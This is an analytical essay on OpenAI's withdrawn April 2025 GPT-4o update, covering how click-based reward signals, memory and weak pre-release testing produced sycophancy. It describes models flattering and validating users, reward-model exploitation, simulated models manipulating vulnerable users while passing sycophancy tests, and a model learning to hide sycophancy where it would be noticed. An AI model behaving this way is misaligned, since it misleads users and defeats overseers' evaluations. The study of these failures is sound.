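If this is negative, no penalty is needed. They proved that, of all the models that meet this condition, the penalty produces the one closest to what training would have produced without it. The penalty should therefore sacrifice as little as possible of the company's other training goals.

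In the worked example at *w* = 0.4, the penalty would be 0.02, just enough to cancel the agreeing answer's lead. Agreement would fall from 34% to 30%, its level before reinforcement learning, which is the baseline for the guarantee. Users, however, would compare the model with the previous version, which agreed 2% of the time with the primary signal alone. Returning to that level would require a penalty of 0.32.

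The penalty also depends on software that can recognise agreement and tell when the user is wrong. A model can agree by leaving something out or by accepting the way a question is framed, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its faults. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score.

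Such a correction may not work everywhere. *One Bias After Another* reports attempts to remove from reward models the internal pattern that distinguishes agreement with a user's suggestion from disagreement. Afterward, one model gave in to the user's suggestion less often on a broad test of knowledge (36% of cases instead of 50%) but more often on mathematics problems (89% instead of 76%).

### When the person who asks also rates the answer

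People who rate answers may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues call the second reason self-agreement. Someone who rates answers to their own question shares any belief they put into it, whereas an independent rater may know that the belief is wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the feedback comes from the people who wrote the prompts than when it comes from independent raters.

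Thumbs data fit the description well, since the person who clicks is normally the person who typed the message. If the conjecture is right, shifting some influence from independent raters to users' clicks would make a model more sycophantic, even if users were no vainer than anyone else.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of voters and annotators gives the idea mixed support. Of the two groups, only Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own questions, favoured validation of invalid moral or personal claims. But when users made invalid claims of any kind and seemed open to criticism, these voters leaned slightly towards the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 percentage points. People who judge answers to their own questions do not always reward agreement, and some want to know if they are wrong.

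A proper test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask people to rate several answers to their own questions, ask strangers to rate the same answers, and train a reward model on each set of ratings. Because the questions and answers would be identical, any difference between the two models would come from the raters.

### How much do people prefer agreement?

Researchers suspected well before the April update that human preferences were causing sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, examined a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. The researchers described each pair by 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to see which ones predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases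 was consistently among the best predictors. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

This result became a standard explanation of sycophancy, but it doesn't account for whether the user was right. If a user correctly says that the Earth orbits the Sun, a good answer will agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid before deciding whether agreement was appropriate. They applied the grader to Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and the same Anthropic dataset, and calculated the margins in favour of the more agreeable answer.

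| Margin in favour of agreement (percentage points) | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the margins shrank to 2.3 points in the Anthropic data, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also slightly less likely to push back against users who were right. On this evidence, people do not always want flattery, so their preferences alone do not explain why models learn it from human feedback.

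The grader matched the majority view of three human raters on 92% of 299 test cases. The overall margin was also positive in every dataset with two other AI graders, though the graders often disagreed about individual answers.

Training can amplify a weak preference into a large effect. Suppose, in another invented case, that answers agreeing with the user win 55% of comparisons against answers correcting the user. A standard reward model would give agreement a lead of 0.2 points, the natural logarithm of 55/45. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time and no other signal affects the result, training with β at 1 raises agreement to 34%, but training with β at 10 raises it to 76%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the preference data, so the small margins they found do not show that training would have a small effect. They also point out that a dataset full of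 justified agreement could teach a model that agreement in general earns a reward.

In a second experiment, they did train models, using scores from an AI judge instead of people. They deliberately chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another AI model wrote a marking scheme for each value. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the scheme for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, the researchers also used a scheme that favoured the opposite of each value.

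They then trained a small version of Llama 3.2 under each scheme. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% for those trained under a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 at the end.

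This is a small effect, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. When they picked 20 values at random, some schemes increased sycophancy and others reduced it. But the effect appeared for all 20 of the values they had deliberately chosen, and it was still growing when training stopped. This supports the general idea behind OpenAI's explanation, that a signal meant to reward something desirable can also reward agreement, and that training gradually amplifies this incentive. It is not evidence of how large the effect was in GPT-4o, a far larger model whose training differed in ways OpenAI has not described.

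### Memory and the user's profile

OpenAI was more cautious about memory than about clicks. Later experiments on other versions and other companies' models have found stronger evidence.

In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages, each written for a fictional user and designed to elicit agreement with a false or doubtful claim. Without any information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, the rate rose by 6.97 percentage points, more than double the effect of the marking schemes.

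All 14 models became more sycophantic. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and GPT-4o went from about 28% to 46%. This shows that some version of GPT-4o was very sensitive to remembered information about a user. The study does not identify the version, so the result can't show whether the withdrawn update was unusually sensitive.

The researchers found that a profile of a different person made little difference to the rate of inappropriate agreement, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding slightly reduced it. Giving the model more to read therefore doesn't explain the effect by itself. Personal conversations raised the rate by about two points, even when they came from a different fictional user. Putting a long technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's total effect to 2.4 points above the baseline.

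These figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The fictional users had unusually clear preferences, and the messages were written to exploit them. A real profile might mention details, such as a job, a pet or a disliked food, that have little to do with the user's next question.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks in place of whatever they normally used, and collected an average of 90 queries from each. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every case. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong.

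The models gave sycophantic answers in 30 to 73% of cases when they had no information about the user. Adding a memory profile that an AI model had condensed from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Giving these models the full conversations instead raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the profile's accompanying instruction to personalise the answer may matter more than the information itself. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the conversations, so memory does not necessarily make a model more sycophantic.

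A user profile can trigger sycophancy even when it contains nothing relevant to the question. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted cases of sycophancy by how many different user profiles triggered it on the same question. In 58% of cases, at least three-quarters of the profiles did, and only 5.5% of cases were specific to a few profiles. This seems to conflict with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a stranger's profile had little effect. The results may differ because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit one particular user.

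The current conversation can also lead a model to agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality and found that sycophantic validation was the most common way this happened, well ahead of outright invention. The risk grew over most of these conversations because users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. The study was observational, so it can't separate the model's growing readiness to agree from the user's increasingly extreme claims.

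All these studies examined finished models. They show that information about a user can make a model more sycophantic, but they don't show the effect of OpenAI's April change to memory. Memory could also matter during training, if the model learns that certain kinds of user reward agreement. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model could tell from background descriptions alone which users to encourage in harmful behaviour. OpenAI has not said whether its training conversations included such information.

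### How far OpenAI's explanation holds up

OpenAI's account of a weakened primary signal is arithmetically possible, and Shapira and colleagues' theorem applies to any combination of scores. No published experiment shows that this happened in GPT-4o, or even that the primary signal had restrained sycophancy as well as OpenAI believed. Altman complained about the last couple of updates, which suggests that the restraint was already weakening before April.

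There is better evidence for the parts of the explanation that concern clicks and memory. Users reward some answers that flatter or mislead them, and optimising for a score that favours agreement produces more agreement. The New York Times's report that OpenAI's own teams blamed too much weight on exchanges users liked also supports this account. The evidence on memory is now stronger than OpenAI's remark suggested, at least for profiles placed close to a question. It is still unclear how much either contributed in April. The rollback helped confirm that something in the update was responsible, but it removed all the changes at once, so it did not isolate the effect of any one of them.

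Only an ablation could separate the effects of the click signal, memory and fresher data. OpenAI would have to retrain the model without one of these changes, keep everything else the same and measure sycophancy on a fixed set of prompts. It may have done this privately, but it has published no such results. Testing every combination of the three changes would require eight versions of the model. OpenAI would also have to test each version with and without a user's memories, to distinguish memory's effect in training from its effect in conversation.

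Removing one change at a time would not be enough. In the worked example, two equal changes raised agreement from 2% to 34%, and taking either one away brought it back to 10%. Each would seem to account for about three-quarters of the increase, so their shares would total more than 100%. To detect this, OpenAI would also need to add each change on its own to the old model. If the click signal alone produced most of the flattery, the simpler explanation, too much weight on users' approval, would be right, but if no single change did much and the combination did, OpenAI's more complicated explanation would be right.

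## Why the tests before release did not stop the update

OpenAI put the April update through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by its staff and a small A/B test. Only the hands-on testers raised doubts. The company released the model anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it.

### What each check could catch

OpenAI's offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts to score a model on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. The April update's results "generally looked good", including on the automated tests of behaviour, but OpenAI later judged that those tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

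OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch by themselves, and it designed them mostly around misuse by malicious users. In one example of such misuse from the *Model Spec*, someone who wants to build a bomb asks for the volume of a sphere, and the model should refuse. A user who says they have stopped taking their medication isn't asking for anything forbidden, so a test of whether the model refuses would miss a bad answer.

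OpenAI also tests answers about suicide and health, which are more relevant to sycophancy. In conversations about mental health, the *Model Spec* directs the model to avoid "unrealistic reassurances" and "normalizing harmful behavior". But OpenAI also recommends praising the user's strength and resilience, so good and sycophantic answers can use much of the same wording. The company has not published the update's results on the suicide and health tests. It also had tests for deception and hallucination (making up facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

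If a model might be among the most capable in existence, OpenAI runs further tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also has people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour from such models and from risky new products, a practice called red teaming. Red teamers might well have noticed the flattery, but OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and does not say that it arranged any red teaming for it.

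In the hands-on tests, which OpenAI calls vibe checks, experienced model designers who know the *Model Spec* well talk to a new model and judge whether it seems helpful, respectful and true to the company's rules. According to OpenAI, some of them said that the April model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. The New York Times's sources remember a more specific complaint. The testers could only advise. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it "now" understood that personality problems should block a launch, which implies that such problems had not blocked one before.

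The A/B test's three measures (clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use) are averages, which can hide harm to a minority. If a new model makes 97 users in 100 slightly happier and encourages the other three to do something dangerous, the average still goes up. Those three may also click thumbs-up, since the Anthropic study of rated conversations found that users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave more thumbs-up than average. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

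### Why a model trained on clicks does well in a test of clicks

OpenAI trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings from users, then counted such ratings as evidence that the update was good. This test was circular because, if users reward flattery, the training makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then improves its test results.

Han and colleagues found a close link between a reward model's scores and how often Meta's users reacted with hearts. They had ten versions of Meta's chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and scored the answers with a heart reward model. They then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts Meta had seen when it tried that version on real users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

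With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8 by a standard calculation, but the scores still predicted users' behavior well. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts, so the result was a fair test of the reward model.

Reinforcement learning raises this kind of score. If higher scores go with more hearts from real people, a chatbot trained to score higher should win an A/B test that counts hearts. The two versions that Meta trained on hearts behaved this way. Their average scores were 18% and 33% above the baseline's, and in live use they got about 10% and 28% more hearts. The live gains were smaller than the gains in score, perhaps because the chatbot had learned some things that raised its score without pleasing people. But the 10% gain is uncertain, and the reward model overestimates hearts so much that the percentages aren't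 strictly comparable.

If Meta had judged only by hearts, it would have picked the version that gained 28%, which also kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

An A/B test of this sort can still show whether the training worked. If real users had found the trained model's manner grating, the test would have shown that the reward model's predictions were wrong. But it doesn't measure whether the things users reward are good for them.

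Only one of the three measures in OpenAI's A/B test, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, matched the new reward signal. OpenAI has not said that it trained the update on either of the other two, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. But all three depend on what users like at the time, so a flattering model could do well on each of them. In an A/B test on real users, the person who judges the answer always wrote the prompt too. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers this a probable cause of sycophancy, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

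OpenAI also relied on users' approval to choose between candidate models. This resembles best-of-N sampling, except that OpenAI was choosing a model rather than an answer. Even if the candidates had differed in flattery only by accident, picking the users' favourite would have tended to select one of the more flattering versions.

Han and colleagues recommended using their heart score to decide which models to release, but only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety. They warned that the score, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone. They intended it only to stop a version that users would like less than the current one. OpenAI gave users' approval a larger role when it treated good results as a reason to set aside its testers' doubts.

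### The decision to launch

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at consumer technology companies, and he wanted to know how people used the product. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

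HH, the version that OpenAI released, did well on this measure, according to four employees. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought something was wrong with HH. One member said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, according to three employees.

The team's complaint also gave reason to doubt the A/B result. A chatbot that prolongs conversations and praises people will probably get more use, so the fault the team had noticed may have produced some of the good figures. Anyone weighing the complaint against the A/B result needed to know why users were coming back, and they couldn't learn that from usage figures alone.

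OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is reasonable for most products, since people abandon tools that don't help them, but OpenAI had grounds for caution about heavy use. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed anyone, because troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often, but it does make a rise in daily use poor evidence that users are better off.

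In March, Altman and other leaders had received another warning, a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into the emails. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said they alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before. The emails concerned earlier versions of the model, and neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that anyone brought them up when deciding whether to launch HH.

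OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update despite good test results, based only on "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It has not named the people who made the decision. The Georgetown Law brief lists who they were among its open questions, along with how the update scored on OpenAI's internal measures and what score a model needed for release.

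OpenAI has experts try each model because they may catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss. The vibe check therefore worked as intended when the experts were uneasy about a model whose numbers looked good. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was to trust the numbers over the experts. The company did have some reason to go ahead. By its own account the testers' doubts were vague, and a company that held back every model some employee disliked would release very little. But waiting would have done little harm, since nothing in the update's release notes was urgent, and a few days might have been enough to work out what the testers disliked.

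### The missing test for sycophancy

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. A test score might have carried more weight than the testers' impressions. The company had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model and the model's tendency to mirror them, but had not yet turned these into release tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was already under way when HH came out.

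OpenAI had also begun to test its models against the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) announced a set of difficult prompts meant to show how well models follow each principle in the document. Language models helped write the prompts, human experts reviewed them, and OpenAI published them. If the prompts covered every principle, they tested the rule against sycophancy. But OpenAI presented them as a way to measure progress and did not say that a model needed a particular score to be released.

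OpenAI has only partly explained why its tests did not stop the update. It wrote that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it was tracking, and that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. The *Model Spec* makes a similar distinction. Its rules against helping with crimes and encouraging self-harm apply at the platform level, so neither users nor outside developers can override them, while its rule against sycophancy is a default that a user may change. OpenAI seems to have reserved its strictest tests for the rules that users and developers cannot override, although a default that most users never change affects far more conversations than a rule about bomb-making.

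Researchers outside OpenAI had published suitable tests long before the update. Anthropic developed one in 2022, and the Georgetown Law brief links to two public collections. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the claim that lava is the only hazard during a volcanic eruption. They found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a convincing answer that confirmed the misconception over a more accurate one. OpenAI could have run a similar test on its new click signal before training with it.

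A tester could use the same misconceptions on a finished chatbot by stating each one as a belief, asking the chatbot about it, and counting how often it agrees. Asking the same questions without stating a belief would show whether the chatbot could answer them correctly. The test would not need to be large. If the old model agreed with 20% of the 266 statements and the new one with 35%, the difference would be about four times its standard error, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

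Besides making factual mistakes, the April model praised people's work and plans too much. The *Model Spec* contains an example that could test for this. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. The haiku doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The acceptable answer praises the poem's specific details, suggests adding a sensory one and mentions the syllables, while the unacceptable answer only gives praise. A human or automated grader could check a few hundred such answers for any useful criticism.

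Some cases are harder to grade. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user says that a definition of the electoral college is "kind of bad". The answer that OpenAI marks as sycophantic disagrees with the user and calls the definition great. A test that only counted agreement would not flag this answer.

### Adler's criticism

Steven Adler, who spent four years at OpenAI and led its testing for dangerous capabilities, has been the most persistent critic of the missing test. The day before the rollback was complete, he told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those it wanted. After the long post came out, he credited OpenAI with saying plainly that it had not tested for sycophancy, and hoped it would now write tests for every goal in the *Model Spec*. In October he argued in a New York Times opinion piece, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral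 hazard*, that the risk had been known for years and that a company could check for it for less than $10 of computing power.

That figure is plausible for a few hundred short answers. It leaves out the work of writing good prompts, checking the grader and deciding how much sycophancy is too much, but none of this would have been a serious obstacle for OpenAI.

It is less certain that a test would have stopped the launch. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asked what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Simulations by Williams and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because models that had learned to manipulate vulnerable users often scored no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests. OpenAI would also have needed a good baseline. Altman thought the previous version was too sycophantic as well, so comparing HH with it would have made HH look better than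 it was. And a test made of single questions can't detect flattery that builds up over a long conversation. Still, the April model's flattery was so blatant that users noticed it within a day or two, and a test like the haiku one would very probably have detected it.

Testing for sycophancy gets harder once a company trains its models to pass the tests. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes Adler's warning that a model told not to be sycophantic might learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". A sycophancy test would then fail for the same reason as the A/B test, because the company would be judging the model by the same measure it had used in training. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to keep some of its test prompts and graders out of training.

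### OpenAI's promises and the case for a veto

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- approve each model's behaviour explicitly before launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block it;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
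- test more thoroughly whether models follow the *Model Spec*;
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI promised to block a launch if rough measurements or testers' impressions raised concerns, even when the A/B results looked good. This was its most important promise because it directly addressed the decision that had gone wrong. At the end of July, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective measures.

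Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was astonished that behaviour problems could not previously block a launch. He wanted to give the hands-on testers a veto. If they agreed that something was wrong with a model, anyone who wanted to release it would have to find out what was wrong and persuade them to approve it. He recognised that OpenAI's promise was a form of this.

The two proposals differ in who makes the final decision. Under a veto, the testers would. OpenAI promised to take their impressions seriously, but did not say who would judge whether a concern was serious enough, so the same managers could weigh the same evidence and launch again. But a veto would cause many needless delays if testers often feel uneasy about models that turn out fine. OpenAI has not said how often this happens, and outsiders know about the testers' doubts in April because that launch went badly.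 Requiring an explanation before launch, which Mowshowitz considered the bare minimum, would cause much less delay and would have been enough to make OpenAI look into the flattery.

OpenAI's general defence was that "our evals won't catch everything". It argued that it can test extensively for the severe risks it knows about, but that real use helps reveal subtler problems, such as changes in tone. Mowshowitz agreed that no set of tests is complete. He wanted OpenAI to test every rule in the *Model Spec* and to hold a large brainstorming session about faults that no rule yet covered. OpenAI later published prompts for every part of the *Model Spec* that concerns text, but described the results as a "low-resolution view".

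The defence is weak for sycophancy because OpenAI had written a rule against it, had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and had testers who sensed that something was wrong. The company was also not well prepared to learn from real use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

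## What the two posts revealed and what they left out

Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI trained the April model comes from the post of 2 May, and only two paragraphs of it deal with what went wrong in training. The rest concerns how the company tests models, why the tests failed and what it planned to change. The post of 29 April adds little. Together they leave the public record in this state:

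| Subject | What OpenAI disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| New reward signal | Its existence, and its source in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | How clicks became scores |
| Reward model | Nothing | Whether a model predicted the clicks, and how well |
| Click data | That they came from ChatGPT | Amount, dates, filtering, treatment of unrated answers |
| Other reward signals | Some of the questions they cover: correctness, helpfulness, safety, the *Model Spec*, users' liking | The full list, and where each score came from |
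| Primary reward signal | OpenAI's belief that it had held sycophancy in check | What it was |
| Weights | That relative weights shape the finished model | Any value, before or after the update |
| Other changes | Memory, fresher data and "others" | What each change consisted of, and what the others were |
| Evidence on the cause | That each change looked beneficial alone | Any ablation |
| Candidate versions | That a "model candidate" goes through the tests | How many there were, and how they differed |
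| Tests before release | The types of test | Any score or pass mark |
| A/B test | The kinds of measure, and a favourable result | Any figure, the number of users, the duration |
| Hands-on testers | That some had doubts and OpenAI launched anyway | How many, what they wrote, who overruled them |
| System prompt | That OpenAI changed it on 27 April | The old and new wording |
| Restored version | That it was earlier and "more balanced" | Its date, and how sycophantic it was |

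The most serious omission is what the primary reward signal was, because OpenAI's explanation depends on it and one sentence would have disclosed it. If the signal came from paid annotators who ranked answers, OpenAI was claiming that its annotators marked flattery down, and researchers could check whether annotators generally do. If it came from a language model that graded answers against the *Model Spec*, the claim was about that model's grading, and the remedy for a weakened signal might be different.

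The unnamed changes could also matter. *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025), a VentureBeat report, quotes Andrew Mayne, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, on an old dispute over one word in an example prompt. A colleague wanted to replace "polite" with "helpful". Mayne showed that a model focused only on helpfulness became so compliant that a user could steer it into sexual content within a few turns, and "polite" stayed. A prompt is not a reward signal, but the story is a reason not to assume that the changes OpenAI left out were too small to matter.

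The admission about the testers is the strongest evidence of candour in either post, because it made OpenAI look worse and nobody outside the company could have known about the testers' doubts. Franzen found it the most striking part of the long post and asked Altman on X why the company had set its experts' view aside. Altman had not replied when the article came out.

### Were the clicks new?

The two posts describe the role of user feedback differently. On 29 April OpenAI wrote in the present tense that it teaches its models by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". On 2 May it wrote that the April update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on the same feedback. Someone who read only the first post would think OpenAI had relied too heavily on a signal it already used, not that it had added a new one.

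Several commentators concluded that OpenAI had never before trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in this way. Willison wrote that this "appears to be" the first time. Lowe, the former OpenAI researcher, was more definite, but he claimed only that OpenAI had not previously added a reward based on this data.

The long post supports the narrow claim but not the broader one that OpenAI had never trained on users' reactions. OpenAI wrote that the update contained changes to "better incorporate user feedback", which implies that it already incorporated some. It also listed "do users like them" among the things it considers when it chooses reward signals, without presenting this as new. Even the word "additional" could mean that OpenAI added the click signal to an earlier score for how much users liked responses.

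The GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, describes an earlier use of user feedback. To try to make the model invent fewer facts, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, gathered further comparisons from annotators, and trained its reward models on this data. Users' complaints had therefore influenced a reward signal two years before the April update, though not necessarily through the thumbs buttons and not as a separate score.

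The posts are compatible if OpenAI had long used clicks indirectly and began to use them as a direct reward in April. A company can use clicks indirectly, for example, to choose which conversations to show annotators or which answers a model should imitate. Lambert thought OpenAI's use of user feedback in training was probably indirect. But neither post gives the history of OpenAI's use of clicks, so outsiders can't tell whether clicks are dangerous in any amount or became dangerous only when used as a direct reward.

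OpenAI also made different commitments in the two posts. On 29 April it said it was refining its "core training techniques" and revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it disclosed the new reward signal but made no commitment about what would happen to it, and the improvements it listed were about testing, approval and communication. The earlier promise still stood, but readers had to read the two posts together to see what it might apply to.

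### A provisional diagnosis

OpenAI hedged nearly every step of its explanation, which it called an "early assessment". It said that each change "may have played a part", that it "believed" the changes had weakened the primary signal, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The thumbs-up data appears only as an example of the changes, and Franzen pointed out that the company did not blame it outright.

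Other writers left out the hedges. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reported that the company "says it has figured out what went wrong". Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI had given more weight to measures of user satisfaction, and that the system had learned to judge answers by whether they immediately pleased the customer. The inference is reasonable, since adding a click signal gives users' approval more influence, but neither post gives any weights, and OpenAI never described what the model had learned in those terms.

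Six months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Their account of the cause doesn't mention memory or fresher data. They paraphrase the finding without naming their sources or describing any test behind it, so it's unclear whether the teams ran an ablation or agreed on the most plausible cause.

It would also help to know when the teams reached this finding. The Times mentions it directly after describing the war room of Monday 28 April. If the teams had their answer that week, OpenAI's hedged assessment on Friday was more cautious than its engineers were. If the answer came later, that assessment honestly described what the company knew, and OpenAI should have published the firmer conclusion in a follow-up. At the end of July, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only "high-level summaries"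 of its fixes, without technical details or any arrangement for independent verification.

### What two employees added

OpenAI published both posts under the company's name, but two members of staff discussed the causes under their own.

Aidan McLaughlin said the launch system message had unintended effects, a possible cause that neither post mentions. The long post discusses the system prompt only as part of the fix. Willison's later correction rules out only the phrase about matching the user's vibe, so McLaughlin's explanation may still be partly right. The same passage also told the model to make the conversation feel natural and to show "genuine curiosity", and OpenAI is not reported to have ruled out the prompt as a whole.

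The prompt probably contributed modestly or not at all to the sycophancy, and McLaughlin was probably describing the first available fix. He posted the morning after the prompt change, before OpenAI had finished restoring the old model. If a new prompt had been enough, OpenAI probably would not have replaced the model. If the company had published both prompts and kept the April model available to researchers, outsiders could have tested this by running the model with each prompt and comparing the answers.

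Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit in the days before the long post. Franzen and Georgetown Law both quote her as saying that the company had not "bak[ed] in enough nuance" in how it used feedback such as thumbs-up clicks. Jang therefore linked the fault to user approval before the company disclosed the new reward signal. Her explanation is closer to the Times's single cause than to the long post's combination of changes. "Nuance" could mean giving the feedback less weight, filtering it better or treating personal conversations separately, which would be different fixes.

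### Where the Times's account differs

The accounts conflict most sharply over what testers reported. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a Slack channel for discussing sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, which is much harder to excuse than overruling the vague feeling its own wording suggests.

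Both statements could be literally true. The testers may have discussed the problem on Slack without recording it in the formal results of the vibe check. They may also have complained of gushing language and too much eagerness to keep talking, which one manager might classify as tone and another as sycophancy. The word "sycophancy" in the Times's sentence about the channel is the reporters' own. The employees were also recalling the spring after months in which sycophancy had become the accepted name for the problem, which can make a memory more specific.

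Even on a generous reading, the post left out important details about what the team knew before launch. A team that opens a channel to discuss a model's behaviour has more than a passing impression of it, but OpenAI said only that its experts thought the model "felt" slightly off. The channel's dated messages would show what the team knew. Georgetown Law wants to see internal messages, among other records.

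The Times also reported that OpenAI chose HH from a handful of candidate versions, a step the posts omit. OpenAI may therefore have had better evidence about the cause than it published. If some of the rejected versions were trained without the click signal, comparing their answers with HH's would have been a rough ablation that took little extra work, because the models already existed. The Times does not report how the versions differed, so this is only a possibility, but OpenAI could have checked it within days.

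OpenAI also didn't mention that HH succeeded in bringing users back daily. The long post lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures, so the company did not conceal that it looked at use. But it wrote only that users seemed to like the model, which is different from using it habitually.

That omission bears on OpenAI's motives. In early May, Lambert reported that a surprising number of respected people in his field thought the company had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He disagreed and thought it was a simple training and evaluation error. People who train model behaviour at the leading companies had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar".

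The Times's later reporting on return visits shows that this defence is incomplete, but it doesn't prove the suspicion. The people who train a model may never think about retention, while the people who choose which model to release watch it closely. Neither account shows that anyone wanted a flattering model, but a company can end up with one if it rewards return visits without asking why people return.

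### The version that came back

In both posts, OpenAI reassured users that they now had a more balanced model, which was true compared with HH. But GG, the March version it restored, was also sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. Altman was more candid about this in his complaint on X than OpenAI was in either post.

OpenAI may have hinted at this on 29 April, when it wrote that it was "actively testing new fixes" even though it had already withdrawn the update. It would have had less need for new fixes if it had been satisfied with the restored model. Still, a user who read the post would reasonably have concluded that the problem began with one update and ended when OpenAI withdrew it.

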